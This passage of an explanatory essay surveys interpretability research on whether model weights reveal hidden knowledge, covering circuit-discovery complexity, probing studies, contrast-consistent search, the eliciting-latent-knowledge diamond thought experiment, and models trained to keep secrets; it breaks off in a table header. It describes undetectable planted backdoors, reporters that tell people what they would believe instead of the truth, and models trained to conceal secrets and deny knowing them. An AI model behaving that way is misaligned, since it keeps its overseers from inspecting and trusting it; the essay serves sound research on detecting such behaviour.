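The argument against hidden knowledge is strongest when "implementation" includes every weight, and part of it is true. Apart from small rounding differences, the program and the weights determine every activation and output probability for any prompt. So if a model on its own encodes a fact that isn't in the prompt, whatever encodes it must be in the weights.

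But someone can have everything that determines an answer and still be unable to find it. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows whether White can. With unlimited time, a player could find out by examining every possible game, and a person with a model's weights could work out everything the model would ever write. So premise 2 may well be true of someone with unlimited time, but for everyone else it depends on whether there is a faster method than checking every case.

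### Trying every prompt

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the same as GPT-2's, and we want to test every prompt that is exactly 20 tokens long:

```
50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³ ≈ 10⁹⁴ prompts
```

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom were a computer that tested 1,000 prompts a second, testing every possible 20-token prompt, roughly a sentence of text, would take about 3,000 years.

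Most of these prompts are gibberish, but testing only the sensible ones would still take too long. If just 10 tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, which would take about 3 million years at a million prompts a second. We would also have to assume that no gibberish prompt gets an informative answer.

It may still be possible to read a model's knowledge from its weights. A short proof shows that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers, without anyone checking every pair. Similarly, someone who understood how a model works could predict its answers to a whole class of prompts without trying them. Nanda and colleagues came close to this with their model for addition modulo 113, but it has only 12,769 possible inputs, so they could also have tested every one. A large language model has too many possible inputs to test, so we would need to find a way to predict its answers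 from its weights.

### A chip with nothing hidden

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much they could learn from complete data on a system that people already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record all of its roughly 3,500 transistors at every moment and remove any of them, which neuroscientists can't do with the cells of a brain. Then they studied the chip with standard methods from neuroscience.

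When Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped only one of the games, such as Donkey Kong, from working. Those transistors carry out simple operations, such as a step in an addition, that the game happened to need. The chip has no part responsible for Donkey Kong, though a researcher who saw the same result in a brain might think she had found one. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity correlated with the brightness of the screen, although these had no direct role in producing the picture. The patterns were real, but they didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

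The study shows that complete data and respectable methods can lead to the wrong explanation. It doesn't show that a microprocessor is impossible to understand, since the engineers who designed this one knew how it worked. Researchers who study language models have some better tools, such as interventions whose results they predict in advance. But except for compiled models like Tracr's, they have no engineer's design to check their explanations against.

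### How hard is it to explain one decision?

Better methods might solve the problem, so it would help to know whether a fast, general method could exist. Computer scientists study this by analyzing how the computation required grows as a problem gets larger.

Computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n. If n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. *NP* is the class of problems for which we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as we can with a completed sudoku, even if finding one seems to take far longer. *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for all of NP. Most computer scientists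 believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so every hardness result here depends on that assumption or a similar one.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this to questions about a single decision. They imagine a journal whose software accepts or rejects papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted. Or she might ask which features were enough to reject it whatever else it said, such as a length of more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. The researchers compared three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs:

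| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Are these inputs enough to settle the decision? | Tractable | Tractable | coNP-complete |
| Are any k inputs enough to settle it? | NP-complete | Tractable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | Tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

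coNP is the mirror image of NP. We can quickly check a proof that the answer is no, such as an accepted paper with the same length and font size as the rejected one. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably stay hard even with a machine that answered NP questions instantly. #P-complete problems ask how many solutions there are instead of whether there is one.

A weighted sum is easy to interpret because increasing a given input always moves the result in the same direction. To reverse a decision, we can rank the inputs by how much they contributed to it and change the largest contributors first. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on the others. A simple example is XOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 changes the output to 1 if B is 0, but to 0 if B is 1, so no ranking of the two inputs works in every case.

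Barceló and colleagues also prove that we can build any logical formula into a network's weights. The building blocks use the same operation as a transformer's feed-forward layer:

```
NOT A   = max(0, 1 − A)
A AND B = max(0, A + B − 1)
```

A fast, general way to tell whether some input makes a network output 1 would also let us quickly determine whether any given logical formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem. Auditors face a similar question when they want to know whether any prompt will make a language model write a particular sentence.

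### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Researchers who look inside a model usually want to know which parts produce an answer. They call a set of such parts a circuit. The parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku that calculate 36 + 59 are an example. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made only of feed-forward layers. Transformers also contain feed-forward layers, so the results apply to searches for circuits among a transformer's individual neurons.

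One of their problems is:

```
Given: a network M, an input x and a number u
Find:  a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x),
       or report that there is none
```

Here C(x) is the network's output when we remove every neuron outside the circuit. The researchers prove that this problem is NP-complete. We can check a proposed circuit by running it once, but there are too many possible circuits to try them all. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so the number of possible circuits made from them has more than 11,000 digits.

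In this version, the circuit has to work for only a single input. If it has to match the network on every possible input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because even checking a proposed circuit can require searching through all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits match a model on the researchers' examples but fail on others.

The problem is still hard when the network is shallow. It is also hard to find a circuit that is merely close to the smallest possible size, since the researchers prove that several standard kinds of approximation are intractable too.

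But some less ambitious questions are tractable. Suppose we remove neurons one by one until none are left. The full network gives the original answer and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron must change the answer. We can find such a point by repeatedly halving the part of the list where one must lie, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The result is a circuit that gives the original answer but stops giving it if we remove one particular neuron. The circuit may also contain thousands of neurons that contribute nothing to this answer.

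It is also tractable to find neurons that are strongly active for every example in one set and only weakly active for every example in another. If a model has a neuron that responds only to questions about Texas, someone with a good list of questions about Texas and other places can find it. But someone has to think of Texas first, so this method works much better for checking whether a model represents a particular thing than for listing everything it represents.

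These results are evidence against the idea that having all the weights guarantees a fast way to answer any question about them. They don't show that a particular fact is hard to find, because they are about circuits and decisions, and nobody has defined "what does this model know?" precisely enough to prove how hard it is to answer.

### Are trained networks easier?

An NP-complete problem is hard only in the sense that no fast method solves every case, so most cases can still be easy. The worst cases may be strange networks built to encode logic puzzles. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. Programs called SAT solvers handle many large logic problems well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues show that we can translate the search for a circuit that works on one input into such a problem. We can't translate the search for a circuit that must work on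 every input this way, unless a widely held assumption is false.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Current search methods often give conflicting results, and many of the circuits they find don't reproduce the model's behaviour. This is good evidence that the methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that trained networks are hard to understand, because the methods might just be bad.

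A trainer could also deliberately make a network hard to inspect. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, under stated assumptions, nobody can reliably detect some planted behaviours in certain networks, even with a full description of the network, including every weight.

### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it may not match the model on others. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to prove that a circuit will match the model throughout a given range of inputs. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use a program called a verifier to calculate limits on the outputs for the whole range at once. If the verifier can show that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount,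 the guarantee covers every input in that range.

They tested the new method on networks that process images. Circuits found by ordinary sampling methods could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to the picture, whereas the new method can certify that its circuits keep matching within a chosen range. But that range includes only small changes to chosen pictures, so the guarantee covers only a small part of what the network can do. With text, changing a single word in a prompt can completely change what is being asked.

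Hadad and colleagues also show why a circuit can look smaller than it is. In their toy example, six components combine by XOR (written ⊕), and the result always equals the second input, x₂:

```
v₁ = x₂         v₂ = x₁         v₃ = x₁
v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂    v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂    v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0
```

The circuit made of v₁, v₂ and v₃ gives the right answer, but v₁ would also give it alone, because v₂ and v₃ cancel out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so all three look essential to someone who tests components only one at a time, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors.

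*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that a circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. This helps with another common complaint, that a slightly different set of examples can produce a different circuit. As the paper's conclusion notes, a certified circuit is still not a complete account of the model, because it captures only part of the computation.

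### Several explanations that all fit

Even someone who could search every possible circuit might still find more than one explanation. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logic gates such as XOR, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers started with possible algorithms and looked for them inside the network, more than one fitted perfectly, and the same algorithm could fit different parts of the network.

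A network with four neurons, which we can design by hand, shows how two circuits for XOR can both fit:

```
h₁ = max(0, A + B)      h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)
h₃ = max(0, A − B)      h₄ = max(0, B − A)

score = ½h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄
output = 1 if the score is above ¼, otherwise 0
```

| A | B | Score from h₁ and h₂ | Score from h₃ and h₄ | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
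| 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using only h₁ and h₂, the network computes "at least one input is 1, but not both". Using only h₃ and h₄, it computes "A without B, or B without A". Each pair gives the right output in all four cases. A researcher who found only one pair would have an explanation that predicts every output correctly but leaves out half of the network.

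The network in this example seems to run two algorithms at once, so a full explanation would mention both. Some interpretations also differ mostly in wording. We could say that h₁ detects "at least one" when it is active, or that it detects "neither" when it is zero, and change the rest of the explanation to match. But Méloux and colleagues also found algorithms that take different intermediate steps and still fit the same network perfectly, and neither point obviously accounts for those.

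It is less clear how much this matters for knowledge. The two pairs of neurons support different explanations of how the network computes XOR, but either pair is enough to show that it can. Someone who only wants to know whether a model has information about Burundi may not care which of several circuits retrieves it. But it matters a great deal to someone who wants to remove the information. If we delete h₃ and h₄, the network still computes XOR, because h₁ and h₂ are enough. A developer who deletes the only circuit she has found for a dangerous fact could likewise leave another one working.

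An explanation may not need to be the only one possible if it predicts what a model will do in new situations and lets us change the result as we intend. By this weaker standard, the finding that Texas features lead Claude to answer "Austin" is useful even if another description of the same calculation would work equally well.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that circuits and interpretations don't match up one to one, and suggest comparing families of them. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To test this, they take two models and make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect its answers. If the two models work the same way, a variant's activations should be about as similar to the other model's as to those of the model it came from. Their score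 is close to 1 when you can't tell from the similarities which model a variant came from, and close to 0 when you always can.

They first tried this on models whose methods they knew, because they had written the programs in RASP. The task was to decide whether a list of 10 numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted the numbers, and they made 100 variants of each. Models that ran the same program got high scores. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The method could therefore distinguish models that gave nearly the same answers but computed them differently.

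Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models of various sizes on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had also found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a much larger one that works in the same way. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

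The comparison doesn't require anyone to know how either model works, which is its main attraction. But we can't learn what the shared method is from a high score, so someone still has to work that out for at least one of the models.

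## Do models encode facts that their answers do not show?

Researchers can look for hidden knowledge without first working out how a model computes its answers. They take a list of possible answers to a question and score each one twice, once using the model's output probabilities and once using its activations. If the activation-based scores separate right answers from wrong ones better, the model may encode facts that its answers don't show.

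### Ranking a list of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. They form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question, and count how often the right answer gets the higher score:

```
K = pairs where the right answer scores higher / all pairs
```

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and there are five candidate answers: Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane. If Sydney scores highest and Canberra second, Canberra scores above three of the four wrong answers, so K is 0.75. K is 1 if the right answer scores above every wrong one, and random scores give about 0.5. A model that always wrote the top-scoring answer would write Sydney and get no credit on an ordinary test.

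An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

The researchers could not test every possible external score, so they tested three. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer when asked the question. The second adjusts this probability for length, because each extra token makes a long answer less probable. For the third, they show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability that the model answers yes. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations.

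In one example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
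| BMW engines | No | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, and the probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight. K measures only this ranking. But the probe gives even its top-ranked answer a probability below one half, so anyone who used it to judge the answers one at a time would reject them all.

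### What 1,000 answers left out

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about who wrote a book, who someone is married to, which company makes a product, or which record label represents a musician. The researchers avoided subjects such as capital cities because there are only about 200 capitals, so they are too easy to guess.

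For every question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the one it gives at temperature zero. A larger model from another family judged which answers were right, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its judgments by hand. For 64% of questions, the samples didn't include the answer in the researchers' database, so they added it to the list.

The probe ranked answers better than all three external scores did for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's in relative terms, as in a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was good at judging answers it was unlikely to write. By this definition, knowledge that Llama shows when asked to judge an answer isn't hidden, although a user who asks only the original question won't see it.

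For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written it in any of the 1,000 samples. That share fell to 7.2% when the model also had to give the right answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, so some of these answers would probably appear if the model were sampled more times.

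The researchers also let the probe choose the final answer. At temperature zero, the models got 21.2% of the questions right on average. This rose to 23.7% when the probe picked from the 1,000 samples, and to 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to lists that lacked it. So the probe could often pick out a right answer that the model hadn't produced, but only after the researchers had supplied it. Someone who had all of a model's weights and wanted to use a probe to find out who wrote a book would first need to get the author's name onto the list.

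### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a case that looks like hidden knowledge but is mostly something simpler. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems. Each contained premises and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion followed. It followed in half of the problems, and in the rest a single change, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns, made it wrong.

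The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it got exactly half of them right. But a probe on its activations ranked a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96.4% of the time. The researchers had trained the probe on arguments with other logical structures, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

Then they looked at the model's logits for YES and NO. The difference between the two, which they call the margin, scored 0.887 without any probe or training. The model says YES whenever the margin is above zero, and for this prompt it always was. Four invented margins show how a model can rank conclusions correctly and still give the same answer every time:

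| Conclusion | Valid? | YES logit minus NO logit | Answer with the threshold at 0 | Answer with the threshold at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4.2 | YES | YES |
| B | Yes | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| C | No | 2.4 | YES | NO |
| D | No | 1.9 | YES | NO |

Both valid conclusions have higher margins than either invalid one, so the ranking is perfect. With the threshold at 0, the model gets two of the four right, and with the threshold at 3, it gets all four. If B's margin were 2.1 instead of 3.6, it would fall below C's, and no threshold could get all four right.

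The real margins overlapped in this way. Moving the threshold to about 2.9 raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose each threshold using 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one. Putting four solved problems in the prompt raised accuracy by nearly the same amount, to 81.4%, because it shifted the margins until about half were below zero. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy further, to 90.2%.

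Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. In the logic problems, the probe beat the margin by only 0.076 for the smallest model, and by 0.010 and 0.008 for the versions with 4 and 8 billion weights. The 8-billion version wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies, and reading its margins with an adjusted threshold raised its accuracy from 84.8% to 94.2%.

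Part of the probe's success also had little to do with logic. A probe given the activations for the conclusion without its premises still scored 0.817, presumably because some of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. It scored only 0.592 when the altered conclusion was a normal sentence with two roles swapped. With the premises, the score for these swapped sentences was 0.915, so the model seems to compare conclusions with their premises.

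Some results do not fit the threshold explanation. In another task, an ant moves around a grid and the model must judge whether a stated final position is right. For paths of two or three moves, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587. Both scores are weak, but the margin showed less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. In a variant of the logic task, the 4-billion model had to answer with the letters A and B instead of words. For one order of the options, its margin scored 0.03, which means it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

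### Does the threshold explain the 40% gap?

A misplaced threshold can't explain Gekhman's result, because K depends only on the order of the conclusions. Subtracting 3 from every margin in the table above changes the model's answers but not that order. One of the external scores also measures almost the same thing as the margin, since it compares the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect", and the probe still ranked answers better.

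A better prompt might improve that external score, but the solved problems that corrected Villuri's threshold changed the ranking only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the models reason before they judge an answer might help more and is worth testing.

The order could change if some answers, such as common names, got higher logits than others whatever the question. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found such an effect in eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In 67% to 82% of the cases where a model ranked a wrong first token above the right one, the wrong token also scored higher on average across all the questions, and frequent tokens tended to have higher averages. But removing the part of the activations linked to frequency put the right token first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of those cases, so this effect probably explains little of the gap either.

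### Clues in the text

Another of Villuri's findings is a more serious challenge. When models wrote their own conclusions, probes seemed to predict which ones were right, but a simple classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, did as well or better. For the 4-billion-parameter model, under the stricter of two marking schemes, the classifier scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models' wrong answers were often fragments, which anyone could spot without examining the model's internals.

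Similar clues appear in other tests. TruthfulQA is a widely used set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that six features of its answers, including length and number of negations, are enough to tell right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.715. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) compared methods for detecting unsupported claims by Llama 2 13B. Three methods that use the model's internals scored between 0.803 and 0.818, and a deliberately naive classifier scored 0.809. The model made such claims in 95% of the texts it wrote from tables of data but only 31% of its summaries, so a classifier could do quite well just by recognising the type of task.

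The answers in Gekhman's study are mostly short names, whose wording offers fewer clues to whether they are right than whole sentences would. But the probe's training data may have added some. The right examples were all answers that the model gave at temperature zero and that matched the database word for word. The researchers sampled the wrong examples at a temperature of 2, which makes strange wording more likely. The probe could therefore have learned, in part, to prefer a tidy name to an odd one. The right answers that the researchers added during the test also came from the database. In the Volvo example, both right answers include a word from the question, which is another clue.

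This is only a possible explanation, and it would have to account for a large gap across three models and four types of question. The researchers could test it by training a classifier on the text of the questions and answers alone, but they don't report such a comparison.

Another useful control is to train the probe on a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a given model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's activations usually did about as well as probes on the model's own, because both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. On questions that only one of the models got right, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths.

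So the activations seem to contain something about a particular model's memory that other models' activations lack. But predicting whether a model will answer correctly is different from identifying the correct answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling stored information, and that a false answer based on a strong association can produce activations much like those of a true one. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid this confusion by comparing different answers to the same question and by training their probe on questions the model could probably answer.

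### Structured but silent

In *Structured but Silent* (October 2026), Choo, Song and colleagues found a much larger gap, though it concerns the type of request a user is making, not facts about the world. They classified each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything. For instance, "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no processing, and answering it changes nothing. A classification counted as correct only if all three labels were right.

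In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, probes correctly classified 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 requests. When the researchers explained the categories to the same models and gave them four examples, the models' written classifications were correct only 54% to 69% of the time.

However, classifiers that used only the words of the request, with no access to the models, got between 83% and 86% right and also beat the models' answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was 26 percentage points better than the written classifications, and the best text-only classifier was 18 points better. Most of the 26-point gap can therefore be closed without information from inside the model.

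The probes did have an advantage on requests with misleading wording. One request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that something must be looked up, but the answer is in the request. On such requests, the probes got 58% to 62% right, and the text-only classifiers got at most 39%. This is better evidence that the activations contain more information than the obvious wording does.

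The gap between the probes and the models' written answers is still weak evidence that the models failed to express what they knew. The probes learned the categories from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given only a description and four examples. Some of the categories also depend on convention. Under the researchers' rules, "find a hotel" counts as a request that changes nothing, even if the user obviously wants to book one. Choo and colleagues accept that other prompts or further training might lead the models to give the right labels. They compared the probes with written answers rather than logits, so misplaced thresholds could also explain part of the gap.

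Gekhman's paper appeared at a research conference in 2025. The papers by Villuri and Choo are preprints from September and October 2026, and nobody seems to have replicated either yet. All three studies used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, far smaller than the most capable ones, so the gaps they found may not carry over to larger models.

### When another prompt gets the answer

A simpler way to show that a model has a fact it failed to give is to find another prompt that produces it. Ruscio and Thompson did this by changing only the instructions and layout around a question. For each of the eight models they tested, they found between 18 and 45 cases where one version of the prompt produced the right answer and another didn't.

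They then copied the activations at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. This made the correct first token the model's top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Activations from a successful prompt about a different question did so in at most 12% of cases. The failing prompt therefore lacked something specific to the fact, which the model could produce under slightly different conditions.

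Their other tests show why it is risky to infer knowledge from activations alone. They applied the matrix that produces the logits to the middle layers' activations to score tokens at those layers. In 23% to 42% of the failures, the right first token scored higher than the first tokens of other answers of the same type, such as other cities. This could mean the model encoded the answer and lost it in later layers. But two other ways of reading the same activations often picked out different failures, and all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures.

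When Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support at the end of the calculation to the level typical of successful answers, the model ranked that token first in 83% to 92% of the failures. The researchers had to know which token to raise, so this doesn't show that the model knew the answer. The complete answer was right in only 30% to 38% of the failures, since a model that starts a name correctly can still finish it wrongly. Failures in which the middle layers had favoured the right token were no easier to repair than the others. The researchers have corrected an earlier version of the paper, in which an error in extracting the activations distorted several results.

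Researchers can also compare prompts without looking inside a model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests whether a model can reproduce a fact in its original context and whether it can answer questions about that fact. If it can do the first but not the second, the fact is in the weights but the model has trouble recalling it. The paper concludes that recall is now the main obstacle. Unlike a probe, its method works on commercial models whose weights are secret. Someone who asks only the obvious question would miss these facts, but a user could find them by trying other prompts, without access to the implementation.

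### Facts without an answer key

All of these probes were trained on questions with known answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a probe without using known answers. They ran the model twice on each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". Then they looked for a probe that classified one version as true and the other as false.

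If P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities the probe gives to the two versions, it has to make this penalty as small as possible:

```
(P(yes) + P(no) − 1)² + min(P(yes), P(no))²
```

The first part of the penalty is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second part discourages the probe from giving both a probability of 0.5. The total penalty is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. The researchers expected few things besides truth to fit this pattern. They called the method contrast-consistent search.

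They tested it on ten sets of questions, and the average results for five models were:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% |
| The model's answers with a corrected threshold | 67.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% |
| A probe trained on the right answers | 83.7% |

In this early study, correcting a misplaced threshold closed about half of the gap between the model's own answers and the new method (4.4 of 8.4 points). Burns and colleagues had already taken this into account.

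The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. This hardly affected most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The new method's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggested that the misleading examples had changed the model's answers without changing what it encoded.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the penalty can't single out truth. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". A probe can give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 after "Shed" and 0 after "Banana", and do the opposite for the "No" version. For each question, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the penalty is zero. A probe can do the same with any property that divides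 the questions into two groups.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also checked whether the method finds them. They asked a model with 70 billion weights whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. The method's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from Alice, described as an expert whom everyone agrees with. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

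The activations still contained information about the reviews. When the researchers plotted the activations, positive and negative reviews formed separate groups within the larger groups for Alice's opinions. The method had found the most prominent difference, which was Alice's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same point about the original method. That method first removes the difference between prompts that end in "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

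Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods of this kind to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what it represents someone else as believing. They noticed the mistake with film reviews because they knew which reviews were positive. Someone using the method on a question nobody can answer would have no such check, even with access to every weight and activation.

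## Can a model keep a secret from people who hold its weights?

Most probes learn from answers that people supply, which is a problem when a model has information that people lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this problem with a story about a diamond. In the paper, "latent knowledge" means information that a model uses but doesn't report.

### The diamond and the camera

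An AI system protects a diamond in a vault. The machinery is too complicated for the owners to operate, so the system searches through possible sequences of actions. Its predictor works out what the security camera would show after each sequence. The system carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

A video can show a diamond because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, a model that predicts the video must take the picture into account somewhere in its calculations. Its owners see only a video of a diamond, even though they have all of the model's weights.

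They could train a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would write the training answers for simple cases that they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce two very different reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

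| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably label the cases in the first two rows, and both reporters get them right. The two reporters therefore have the same loss, and nothing in the training data favours the direct translator. Adding the case with the faked picture would reward the human simulator, because a person who had seen only the video would label it "Yes".

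This doesn't mean training would produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained this way would turn out honest, but they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. Their employer, the Alignment Research Center, held a contest to find one. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

In one proposal's example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the human simulator's answer switches from "No" to "Yes", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's activations barely change. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might store its information as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a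 small change that reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too. The organisation found counterexamples to all the main types of proposal, but these don't show that any method would fail on a real model, only that it could.

Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with film reviews came close to a real case. Their probes were meant to detect whether a review was positive, but instead detected the opinion of Alice, a character mentioned in the prompt.

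### Three planted secrets

Nobody has trained the predictor in the story to withhold information, so it isn't concealing anything. Researchers study concealed knowledge by training a model to keep a particular secret and then testing whether others can find it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret. Some of the models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. Another follows a coded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but never reveals what the code means. The remaining models answer as if they knew the user's gender. When a user asks how much iron to eat, the model trained to assume the user is a woman recommends 18 mg a day, and the one trained to assume the user is a man recommends 8 mg. Both models say they can't tell when the user asks, "What is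 my gender?"

A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. It knew what kind of secret to look for and saw one prompt with the model's answer. In some tests, the researchers also gave it words or descriptions that they had extracted from the activations. In others, they gave it an extra answer that they had obtained by changing the format of the prompt, which doesn't require access to the weights. The table shows the best result for each approach:

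| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
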